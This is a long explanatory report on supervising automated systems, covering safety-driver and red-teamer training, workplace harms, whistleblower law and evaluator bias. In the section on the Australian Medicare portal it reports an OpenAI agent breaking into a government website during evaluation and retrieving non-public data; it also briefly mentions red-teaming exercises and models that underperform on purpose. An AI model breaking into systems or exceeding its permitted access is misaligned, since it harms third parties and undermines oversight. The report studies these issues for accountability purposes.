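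In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked perfectly for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. With only 23 usable participants, the exact percentages are uncertain, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the gap had almost disappeared, at 22% against 18%. This was because the students who had only heard a warning had now experienced a miss themselves, and most of them learned from it, not because the training had worn off. It hardly matters when people learn this in a simulator, but on a public road, an untrained supervisor may learn to be careful from a failure that also kills someone.

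However, the students learned only a narrow lesson. At the end of the test, the aid detected a fault but misdiagnosed it, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. A fifth of those who did had looked at all the information they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, much like the drivers in the Volvo experiments who crashed while looking at the obstacle.

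Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Participants who saw these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the specific function that failed. A safety driver who has practised with a car that brakes too late may therefore be no better prepared for one that drifts out of its lane.

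### Videos, manuals and learning from mistakes

Closed courses are expensive, so DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested short training videos, which are much cheaper. Forty people supervised a simulated car that controlled its own speed and helped with steering, with a distracting task available on a tablet beside them. Before the test, 13 watched a video of about eight minutes on the system's limitations, 13 watched one of similar length on the driver's responsibility, and 14 watched neither. In all three groups, an alert warned anyone who looked away from the road for more than three seconds.

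Before any hazard started to develop, people who had watched the video about responsibility took 75% fewer long glances at the tablet than people who had watched no video (95% confidence interval: 35% to 90%). They also took over earlier when a hazard appeared, but were no more likely to take over. The video about limitations produced no comparable benefit.

This result is surprising, because Mackworth found that urging his watchers to be attentive achieved nothing. The video may have worked better because it explained what supervising the car involved. But the session lasted no more than about three hours, so the video's effect could have disappeared by the next morning. Some of the benefit was also limited to situations the video covered. Drivers who had watched it were more likely to prepare for another car changing lanes, which it discussed, but no more likely to prepare for sudden braking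 ahead, which it left out.

Any carmaker could show such a video to new owners. If the video works, part of the difference between testers and users exists only because nobody has tried to teach the users.

Teaching people more about the system may not be enough to make them supervise it better. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, ran two experiments with 60 people each, using training that ranged from videos to practice in a real car. Every kind of training improved people's knowledge, and training in the car improved it more than videos did, but they found no evidence that any kind significantly improved decisions about when to switch the automation off. The experiments suggest that a driver can pass a written exam on the system's limits and still fail to act when the car reaches one. They can't show that training is useless,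 because everyone received some.

Courses in which learners make mistakes and find out why look more promising. In *Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program*, Roberts, Hanson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 36 people to a course of this kind, a user manual or a placebo course. In a driving simulator, those who took the mistake-based course took back control more effectively when the automation reached its limits.

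The Federal Transit Administration's *Interactive PowerPoint Training to Improve Safety Driver Awareness* (2023) describes a similar course for people who will supervise automated buses. Learners click on the spot where a pedestrian might emerge and choose how to prepare. They then switch between a video of the road and a second task, without looking away from the road for more than two seconds or at a dangerous moment. Seven people who took the course improved from 42% to 94% correct. Another seven, who studied the features of an automated Cadillac, went from 49% to 50%. Afterward, everyone in the first group outscored everyone in the second.

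However, the participants were federal employees, not bus drivers, and the researchers tested them on a laptop with the same four scenes they had studied. The results show that people can learn what to do in four situations, but not that they would do it after ten uneventful weeks on a bus route. Bahner and colleagues also tested their students on the day of the training. A safety driver may need the skill months later. This is a good reason for the consortium's refresher courses, but these experiments can't show how often drivers need one.

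### Expert and lay red-teamers

There is much less evidence about training red-teamers. A workshop that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 gives some idea of what a first lesson might contain. Its organisers included the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and the leader of OpenAI's red-teaming work. They planned a 45-minute session that would start by introducing participants to Gandalf, an online platform where users try to make a model reveal a secret password. Participants would then try to provoke harmful behaviour from a popular chatbot and write a one-page report, as expert red-teamers do.

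Forty-five minutes of training cannot make someone an expert on pathogens, and much of what hired specialists contribute comes from years of work in another field. One practitioner quoted in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming, argued that experts from many fields must write the first examples from which automated testing tools can learn. *Reality Check* (2025) claims that small groups of experts learn faster than individuals and so find subtler weaknesses sooner. This may be true, but it supports working in groups as much as it supports hiring experts.

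Ordinary users may also find failures that experts miss. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, and most testing is still in English. A teenager chatting in Tagalog could come across a problem that an English-speaking security specialist would not think to look for.

Expertise probably matters most for judging how serious a failure is. A crowd worker can get a model to produce instructions for making a poison, but usually can't tell whether they would work. A chemist can tell, so they would have less excuse for dismissing the answer as harmless. This difference supports a stricter duty for experts to assess and report what they find, but it does not show that they find more failures, or worse ones, than a large and varied group of amateurs would.

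### Who counts as qualified

Red-teaming has no agreed qualification. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that researchers disagree about its scope, structure and assessment, and some worry that it can be more of a performance than a way of reducing risk. Anyone designing a certification scheme would first have to define the job. For example, a person might pass a test on bypassing a chatbot's safeguards while knowing little about the larger product that contains the model, where some of the weaknesses may lie.

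The EU's code of practice accepts academic degrees and work experience as qualifications for evaluators. These are reasonable signs of ability, but they do not guarantee that someone can spot a broken test or a model that is underperforming on purpose. California's permit for test drivers is closer to a professional licence.

Red-teamers and evaluators described as "trained" may currently have had almost anything from a morning's practice to a career in biosecurity, so it would be unfair to hold them all to the same standard. The developer knows what each tester has learned and is better placed to decide which tasks that tester can take on.

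### A signed course record

A sceptic might suspect that training protects companies more than the public. After a crash, a signed course record shows that the driver had been told about the car's trouble with cyclists, but not that an attentive person could have caught the failure in time, or could have stayed attentive for that long. Rafaela Vasquez's training did not prevent the crash in Tempe, but it meant she could not use ignorance as an excuse.

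The way companies present their training gives this suspicion some support. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests that state officials compare a company's summary of its training with the consortium's own outline, and it lists public trust among the document's aims. Uber reviews the safety plans of companies that want to offer automated vehicles on its platform, but does not verify the evidence behind them. An outsider could confirm that a course covers every recommended topic without knowing whether drivers who complete it catch more failures.

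Defenders of training can reply that untrained supervisors do worse at specific skills, and the experiments largely support this. People without the relevant training missed more silent faults, took longer glances away from the road and were less effective at taking back control. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, but it could still make such errors rarer. Of the students who had practised with missed alarms, 18% still overlooked the next one.

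How much training adds to a supervisor's duty should therefore depend on what the supervisor practised. A driver who has repeatedly taken over on a closed track when the car failed to see a stationary vehicle has little excuse for trusting it to stop for one in traffic. If the driver only signed a sheet that listed stationary vehicles among twenty limitations, they are hardly better prepared than an owner who has read the manual.

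Course records would be more useful if companies also noted how often each driver caught the staged faults. These records could count against the company as well as the driver. If a quarter of its drivers missed a fault on a closed course, where they expected one, the company would know that they were likely to miss more on the road.

### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers could recruit ordinary drivers and randomly give each one a full test driver's course, a short video on responsibility or just the owner's manual. All would then supervise the same simulated car every week for six months. The car's rare failures would include some that the course had covered and some that it had not.

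About a dozen people in each group would be enough to detect a training effect as large as the one on the students' first missed alarm. Detecting a small effect on unfamiliar failures could take hundreds.

The role view would be much stronger if the full course still helped after six months, especially with unfamiliar failures. If the video worked as well as the course, carmakers could close most of the gap between owners and safety drivers by showing it to every buyer. If all three groups performed alike after a month, having taken the course six months earlier would be a poor reason to blame a safety driver more than an owner.

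For red-teaming, a developer could give experts, crowd workers and ordinary users the same model and the same number of hours. Specialists would grade the severity of each failure without knowing who had found it, and the developer would count the serious failures that only one group found. Large developers already work with both experts and crowd workers, so the main extra work would be the grading.

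## Can a paid supervisor refuse, stop a test or speak up?

A well-trained supervisor may recognise a danger but lack the authority to do much about it. A safety driver can brake, but usually needs a manager's agreement to keep a faulty car off the road the next morning. A red-teamer can end a session, but somebody else decides whether to release the model.

Ordinary users who distrust a product can stop using it, losing a convenience or perhaps the price of a subscription. A paid supervisor who quits loses an income, and the test usually continues with a replacement. If people's duties extend only to what they can control, the terms of a job may reduce a supervisor's duties as well as add to them.

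### The cost of objecting

How much a supervisor risks depends on the kind of objection:

| Action | What it can cost a paid supervisor | What it costs an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system in an emergency | Little, unless managers discourage interruptions | Almost nothing |
| Refusing a task | Pay, future shifts or the job | Some inconvenience |
| Reporting a danger to the company | Time, and possibly a manager's goodwill | A few minutes |
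| Telling an outsider | The job, and possibly a lawsuit over confidentiality | Usually nothing |

Fear of being fired cannot excuse a safety driver who sees a pedestrian and does not brake, because braking takes a second and somebody's life may depend on it. Complaining that new drivers seem badly trained is much harder. A driver who works 40 hours a week at $22 an hour would lose about $7,000 in two months without work, and the complaint might achieve nothing. Robbie Miller, who warned Uber before the Tempe crash, was a manager and could write directly to executives.

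Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid. Contractors are even easier to drop, because a company can stop offering them work without giving a reason. Gillespie and colleagues point out that red-teamers on a developer's own staff usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request. When developers send the work to data companies overseas, tracing who did it and enforcing labour protections become harder.

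Some outside experts receive credits to use a model, job opportunities or bragging rights instead of money. An expert with another income can probably decline a task more easily than someone on the payroll. This is a problem for a simple version of the role view, because the wage that is supposed to make the duty stricter can also make it harder to refuse unsafe work.

US federal safety rules protect some refusals. An employer may not punish an employee who refuses in good faith to face a real danger of death or serious injury, if there is no time to have the danger corrected in the usual way. The rule concerns danger to the employee, so it would help a test driver who fears the car will crash into a wall more than one who fears it will hit cyclists.

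Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 also protects workers who take appropriate steps to protect other people from serious and imminent danger. So a safety driver who refused to take out a car that had just ignored a red light would probably have a better case in London than in Phoenix.

### Injuries to test drivers

Safety drivers can themselves be hurt during tests. In August 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch analysed records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It found at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 to test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, robotaxi companies owned by Alphabet and Amazon. According to Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026), 16 of the incidents involved Waymo's driving contractors and up to eight involved Zoox.

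The cars had mostly braked hard or swerved without warning, leaving drivers with whiplash, sprains and back pain. In Phoenix, one driver could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* mentions a steering wheel that turned so fast it caught a driver's hand. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. One said the whole system sometimes shut down, stopping the car abruptly even at high speed.

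These figures do not show how dangerous the job is, because they do not include the number of drivers. If Waymo's contractors employed 500 full-time drivers, 16 injuries in two years would be 1.6 a year for every 100 drivers. With 2,000 drivers, the rate would be 0.4. Both rates are below the average for US private employers, which is a little over two injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. But the figures may miss some injuries, because employers generally record only those that need more than first aid or affect someone's work, and drivers who fear losing shifts may not report problems such as a sore neck.

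Watching the road more carefully would not have prevented most of these injuries. A driver can brake for a pedestrian the software has missed, but cannot easily stop the software from braking for an object that is not there. Making the car brake less readily, as Uber did at Tempe, increases the danger to people outside it. A developer could instead lower the speed, or restrict a version that brakes erratically to a closed course until engineers have fixed it.

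Waymo's arrangement also complicates the employer view. Its testers are employed by Transdev, the transport company that once advertised for a lone shuttle operator, which reported 11 injuries among them for 2025. Transdev can give a driver time off or a different route, but Waymo writes the software. If a driver complains to Transdev about the brakes, Transdev cannot repair them and has an incentive to keep Waymo as a customer. In such cases, the developer should have the duty to fix the danger, even if another company employs the driver.

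### Psychological harm to red-teamers

Red-teamers may spend all day trying to get a model to produce the worst material it can. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have done this work, wrote in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 about its emotional toll and about an image of a severed head that they expected to remember for far too long.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this harm is a matter of workplace safety. They call red-teaming "interactional labor" because the tester plays a malicious person and helps create the disturbing material, whereas a content moderator mainly reviews what other people have posted. Pendse and colleagues believe that taking an active part in creating the material may add guilt and shame to the effects of exposure.

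Only some of their evidence comes from red-teamers:

| Evidence | People studied | Finding | How it bears on red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews by Zhang and others | Red-teamers and other people who handle harmful content for AI companies | Guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness | Direct, but interviews cannot show how common the harm is |
| Well-being measures used by Anthropic | Crowd workers who red-teamed its models | They felt positive about the task | Direct, but for one loosely defined task |
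| A survey | 188 content moderators | 93% had moderate to severe distress, and those with more exposure had more of it | Inferred from a similar job |
| An experiment in virtual reality | People told to give electric shocks to a virtual learner | They showed signs of stress though they knew that the learner was not real | Inferred, and only about short-term stress |

Stress was weaker in the virtual reality experiment when people communicated with the learner only by text, as many red-teamers do with AI. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical research on red-teamers, and describe their own paper as an essay rather than a study. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research contributed to both papers, so their agreement is not entirely independent evidence. The work probably harms some people, but nobody has shown how many, how badly, or for how long.

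Courts have dealt mostly with content moderators rather than red-teamers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who had worked for its contractors. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, but examined them for a lawsuit, so they may not be typical. The work described in a lawsuit filed in California in January 2025 against Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, is closer to red-teaming. Former contractors alleged that they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without proper psychological support.

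The interviews by Zhang and others suggest that people felt worse about themselves the better they became at red-teaming. An ordinary user faces no such conflict, because nobody expects a user to become good at getting a model to describe child abuse. A red-teamer who holds back to protect her health may leave part of the model untested. She does nothing wrong by telling her manager she cannot continue, since the developer can then give the topic to someone else.

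### Protections borrowed from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues look for safeguards in professions that face similar strains. Actors who play violent characters use "de-roling", a routine for separating themselves from the part afterwards. A red-teamer working from home could similarly keep a separate username and chat application for adversarial work. Social workers cope better when their cases vary, so a manager could rotate red-teamers between topics. Conflict photographers manage how much they are exposed to disturbing images, and cut down when they notice personal warning signs such as heavier drinking or missed deadlines.

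These ideas are sensible, but they come from other jobs, and their effect on red-teamers is largely unknown. Several also require a manager's permission. A contractor paid by the task cannot easily take an hour to recover from a role, or choose a gentler topic, without losing money.

Pendse and colleagues therefore suggest a body that would represent red-teamers across companies, as SAG-AFTRA does for American actors. It could bargain for paid recovery time, help contractors get health insurance and bring together people who are otherwise isolated. Non-disclosure agreements usually cover the weaknesses that red-teamers find, but Pendse and colleagues think they may not cover how the work made someone feel. A red-teamer would be wise to check the contract before relying on this.

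Offering therapy is not enough if people are afraid to use it. Gillespie and colleagues mention organisers who considered a red-teaming event safe because nobody had consulted the therapists on call. Stigma could explain that just as well as good health. Monitoring workers' moods can turn into surveillance, and an employer that discovers serious harm may face compensation claims. Some employers may therefore prefer not to find out, which is a good reason to let an independent body collect the information.

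### Three researchers and a confidentiality rule

Confidentiality agreements have a legitimate purpose, since publishing a working attack on a model may help criminals use it. But OpenAI's published terms for outside testers make no exception for danger to the public, so a tester may have to break the agreement to give an urgent warning.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three of its safety researchers, saying that they had violated its policies and broken "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety group (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*). OpenAI had not said what the information was, and nobody had publicly identified the group (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers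 Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*).

Without those facts, it is impossible to say whether the three were careless with secrets or trying to warn someone. Their former colleagues may not know either. Employees who see three people lose their jobs, without learning exactly what they disclosed, may keep quiet even about things the rules allow them to discuss. OpenAI could reduce this risk, without revealing what the three disclosed, by publishing examples of what staff may tell outsiders and whom they may tell.

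### Who whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws limit an employer's power to punish people who report wrongdoing, but they don't cover many of the people who test AI. The most specific is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which applies to "frontier" developers, those that train the most powerful models. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many fields, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act itself. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still pending in the US Congress.

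| Law | Who has protection | Contractors | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Not covered | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act |
| EU directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through their work, including volunteers | Covered, as are subcontractors' staff | Breaches of EU law in the listed fields |
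| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and independent contractors | Covered | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

SB 53 protects members of a developer's evaluation team who report a danger, and the developer may not use a confidentiality clause to prevent a protected report. A crowd worker who finds the same danger while working through a data company has no such protection, although an earlier draft of the bill would have covered some contractors. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

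SB 53 would not help a safety driver worried about one junction. She would have to rely on more general laws, such as California's protection for employees who report suspected breaches of any law or regulation.

The EU directive protects far more people than California's SB 53, and a worker who meets its conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. But the worker must be reporting a breach of the law. A tester who finds a dangerous ability in a model whose developer has followed every rule would therefore have a weaker claim to protection in Europe than an employee covered by SB 53 would have in California.

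Developers hire outsiders partly for their independence and expertise, yet an outside tester in California may have less legal protection than an employee doing the same work. It would be unfair to hold the outsider to a stricter duty to warn the public while giving them less protection for doing so. A developer could provide most of the missing protection by promising in every testing contract not to retaliate against testers who report to a regulator in good faith.

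### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Staff who do report a problem may still have no say over what the company does next. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released by the Australian government:

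| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
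| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the breach happened "during internal training and evaluation", so it did not involve a released product. Information Age names nobody who was supervising the agent, and quite possibly nobody was. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, far more than people could watch.

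It would therefore make little sense to look for an inattentive supervisor. The developer chose to run an agent with fewer safeguards and access to real websites, and had to provide an automatic way to detect when the agent broke into one.

The delay after 12 August is harder to excuse. People at OpenAI knew about the breach by then, but the company took at least 29 days to tell the agency. OpenAI expects its suppliers to report a security breach within 48 hours, and a foreign government has at least as good a reason to want prompt notice.

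OpenAI sent its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public. An ordinary user who had stumbled on the weakness could have used that address without criticism. A company whose agent has broken into a government system owes more than a stranger does, because it caused the breach and has the records of what the agent did. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. This was useful, but the agency took about a day and a half to notice the email.

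Once members of the security team had documented the breach, they had done much of what their role required. They could fairly be expected to ask a manager whether anyone had told the Australians. Emailing the agency themselves would have been a serious risk, because SB 53 protects reports to certain managers and colleagues, California's attorney general and federal authorities, but not to foreign governments. The breach was also far below the Act's threshold for a catastrophe. The duty to notify Australia therefore fell on the company, especially on whoever had the authority to approve the message.

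Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable". *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI apologised and admitted to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that it had handled the incident badly.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company had also begun introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. This may encourage more staff to come forward, but it would not have been enough in the Medicare case, where the longest avoidable delay came after staff had recorded the problem. A deadline for telling the people affected would have helped more there.

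### David Robinson's resignation

An employee who cannot change how a company works can leave and criticise it from outside. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, 12 of them according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). After three and a half years at OpenAI, he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He argued that AI companies were not careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

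Robinson objected to the whole approach of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices.

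He could make this argument without revealing a secret test result. One of his examples was an already public OpenAI breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A red-teamer whose fears are based on a single unpublished experiment cannot do the same. She can resign, but if she keeps the agreement she cannot explain why, and the public will learn very little from her resignation.

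Robinson's seniority also helped him get attention. National Public Radio interviewed him a week after his essay appeared (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). A crowd worker who stopped accepting tasks for the same reason would probably attract no attention. A duty to resign in protest would therefore require junior supervisors to sacrifice a lot for very little public benefit.

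Even senior staff do not clearly have a duty to resign. Someone who stays can argue for a later launch or a franker report, and a replacement may be less willing to do so. The reason to leave is stronger for someone who has tried this for years without success. Robinson was better placed than outsiders to judge which situation he was in.

### When poor conditions excuse a supervisor

An employer must still reduce a risk that a supervisor has given informed consent to, particularly since a driver in pain or a red-teamer who cannot sleep will also protect other people less well. Developers might argue that supervisors knew what they were taking on, because a safety driver knows that a prototype can brake without warning and a red-teamer knows that the material will be unpleasant. That may be true of experienced staff who were told plainly what to expect and had other work available, but it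 is a weak argument when a contractor learned what the job involved only after starting.

How much poor conditions excuse a supervisor's failure depends partly on whether she reported the problem. A test driver whose neck hurts after several hard stops may check a blind spot too slowly. If she had reported the pain and a manager had told her to finish the shift, most of the blame should go to the manager. She would share more of the blame if she had hidden the pain, though not as much if the company did not pay drivers who went home injured.

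Supervisors can often be excused for not telling outsiders about a danger, too. A contractor who has told the developer, and would lose her income by telling a newspaper, has usually done enough. This excuse is weaker when the danger is greater and there are fewer other ways to prevent it. If she had good reason to think that a release would help someone kill thousands of people, and that the developer was ignoring her, fear of losing her contract would not justify doing nothing. She could go to a regulator, and leave any details that would help someone cause the harm out of anything she said publicly.

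Poor conditions are a much weaker excuse for deception. A tired or frightened red-teamer can leave a topic unfinished and say so. She may lose some work as a result, but falsely claiming to have tested the topic puts strangers at risk without their knowledge.

An employer has an extra duty when supervisors risk punishment for objecting, because it can no longer treat silence as a sign that a test is going well. Suppose a company's test drivers make five complaints about the brakes in a month. If they report 90% of the faults they notice, they have probably noticed about six. If they report only 10% because they fear losing shifts, they have probably noticed about 50. The company would receive five reports in either case, so if it punishes complaints, it might conclude that the car is ready for the public when most of the faults have gone unreported.

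### Evidence that companies could collect

Injury rates would be the easiest to establish. Waymo, Zoox and their contractors could publish test drivers' total hours and injuries, separately for employees and contractors. They could also report how many drivers had complained about a vehicle beforehand, how long the company took to respond, and whether those drivers were still working six months later. If drivers who complained lost their jobs more often than similar drivers who did not, it would be hard to blame the others for staying silent.

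To measure psychological harm, a developer could assess red-teamers' sleep and mood before they start, randomly assign them to disturbing or ordinary topics, and repeat the assessments every month. The red-teamers would have to know about the possible harm and be free to stop without losing pay. About 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious distress from 10% to 20%. An outside researcher should hold the individual results so that no manager could use them to decide whom to dismiss.

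Measuring how job security affects speaking up would need a separate experiment. A developer could give contractors the same testing task, plant the same serious fault in it, and instruct them to halt the test if they found the fault, even though halting would mean missing a deadline. Half would have a written guarantee of full pay and further work if they stopped. If many more of that half halted the test, the others' silence would be largely due to their contracts, and the developer could correct it by changing the terms. If the guarantee made no difference, fear of losing work would be a much less convincing excuse for staying silent.

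## Does payment by the developer bias a tester's findings?

A tester may keep quiet about a fault because she fears losing work. Payment may also affect whether she considers it a fault. If her client hopes to release the model next week, she may decide, without meaning to lie, that a borderline result is good enough. An ordinary ChatGPT user who gets a wrong answer has no reason to call it right.

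A developer can influence findings in several ways, and only some of them involve money:

| Channel | How it could soften a finding | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and shares | Delaying a release may cost the tester money | The developer's own staff |
| Repeat contracts | A harsh report may cost the tester the next job | Hired experts and commercial testing companies |
| Access | A harsh report may cost the tester a look at the next model | Outside evaluators, paid or unpaid |
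| Review before publication | The developer can remove or delay a finding | Anyone who has signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Social ties | The tester may not want to embarrass friends or a future employer | Anyone in a small professional community |

Shares probably create a stronger incentive than salary, because an employee normally receives the same salary whatever a test shows. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of her company's shares, and reporting a bad result would delay a release and lower their value by 1%. Reporting it would cost her $20,000. An outside evaluator who refuses all payment avoids that problem but still needs the company to grant access, may have to submit a draft to it, and may have friends there.

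Some testers might knowingly misreport a result, while others might sincerely come to see it as the client does. Nobody has measured either problem well in AI testing, but researchers have run good experiments on both in other fields.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have private auditors measure their pollution for the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers choose their evaluators. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with a different arrangement. They left about half of 473 plants under the existing system and changed four things for the rest:

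- Each plant received an auditor at random, so it could not pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians returned to some plants to repeat the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the back-checks put the share at 59%. The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. The plants cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation in response, presumably because they could no longer buy a favorable report.

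Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so dishonest reporting under the old system was not due only to the kind of people it attracted. But the researchers introduced their changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much the central pool, random assignment and the fear of a back-check each contributed to the improvement.

The closest parallel in AI to the Gujarat auditors is a commercial testing company that wants next year's contract, and so has the same reason to please its client. An evaluator who takes no fees has less reason to please the developer, though the developer can still refuse access next time.

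Checking an AI evaluator's work is also harder. A second technician can measure the same chimney against a legal limit, but no law sets a limit for how deceptive a model may be, and two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith. But AI evaluators often publish under their own names, and thousands of people can test a model after its release, so an evaluator who called a dangerous chatbot harmless would risk public embarrassment. That deterrent disappears if the developer uses the model only internally. AI evaluators are unlikely to overlook offenders on anything like the scale seen in Gujarat, but the experiment is a strong reason not to rely on professional pride where nobody can repeat the test.

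### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

American courts often hear testimony from psychologists and psychiatrists about whether a sexual offender is likely to commit another crime. Experts hired by the prosecution tend to find more risk than experts hired by the defence. That pattern alone does not show that being hired changes an expert's opinion, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them.

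In Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues' *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), 108 paid experts reviewed the same files (four, according to Frontline). Some believed they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that Daniel Murrie recruited practising experts by offering them free training, then deceived them about who wanted their opinion.

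The experts scored each offender with two standard instruments. One depends heavily on judgements, such as whether the offender feels remorse, while the other relies mostly on facts in the record, such as earlier convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores on both. The largest gaps were about 0.85 standard deviations on the instrument that needed more judgement and about 0.4 on the other. A gap of 0.85 means roughly 80% of the prosecution's experts scored the offender above the defence's average.

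Both groups were paid, so the gap came from whom they thought they were helping, not from the money itself. An unpaid evaluator who feels part of a developer's safety effort could become biased in the same way. The experts did not notice their bias, and Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that they still did not think the problem applied to them after the researchers sent them their scores. An evaluator's honest assurance that she feels unbiased is therefore weak evidence that she is.

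This experiment probably applies to AI testing better than the Gujarat one, because it studied skilled people making difficult judgements for a client. It also suggests that loyalty to the developer is more likely to bias findings that depend on judgement, such as whether a model's written reasoning shows an intention to deceive, than findings a program can check, such as whether the model solved a coding task.

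Choosing how to analyse data also leaves room for bias. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a benchmark behind this estimate gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other reasonable analyses of it gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. An analyst who wanted to please a client could choose a convenient figure from that range without inventing anything. METR limited this danger by publishing the range. It is also unclear which figure Anthropic would have preferred, since faster progress attracts customers but worries regulators.

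In court, moreover, the other side can hire its own expert and cross-examine yours. A developer's evaluator usually has no opponent.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations. It lists foundations, individual donors and UK AISI among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that their employees make or direct. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that METR competes with the developers on pay because it has to hire people who might otherwise work for them.

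METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as significant. This access is worth money, and a developer could withdraw it. Donors can have interests too. One of METR's sources is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn has warned about the dangers of AI for years and seems unlikely to want a lenient report, but refusing money from a developer's employees does not remove every financial link to that developer.

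Apollo Research started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. Some outside assessors decline OpenAI's offer of payment, but readers of its system cards cannot tell whose work OpenAI paid for unless it names those who declined.

Taxpayers rather than developers fund the government institutes, but some conflicts of interest remain because governments also want AI companies to invest. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 that covered possible investment in British infrastructure. CAISI, the American institute, is part of the Department of Commerce, which exists largely to promote American business.

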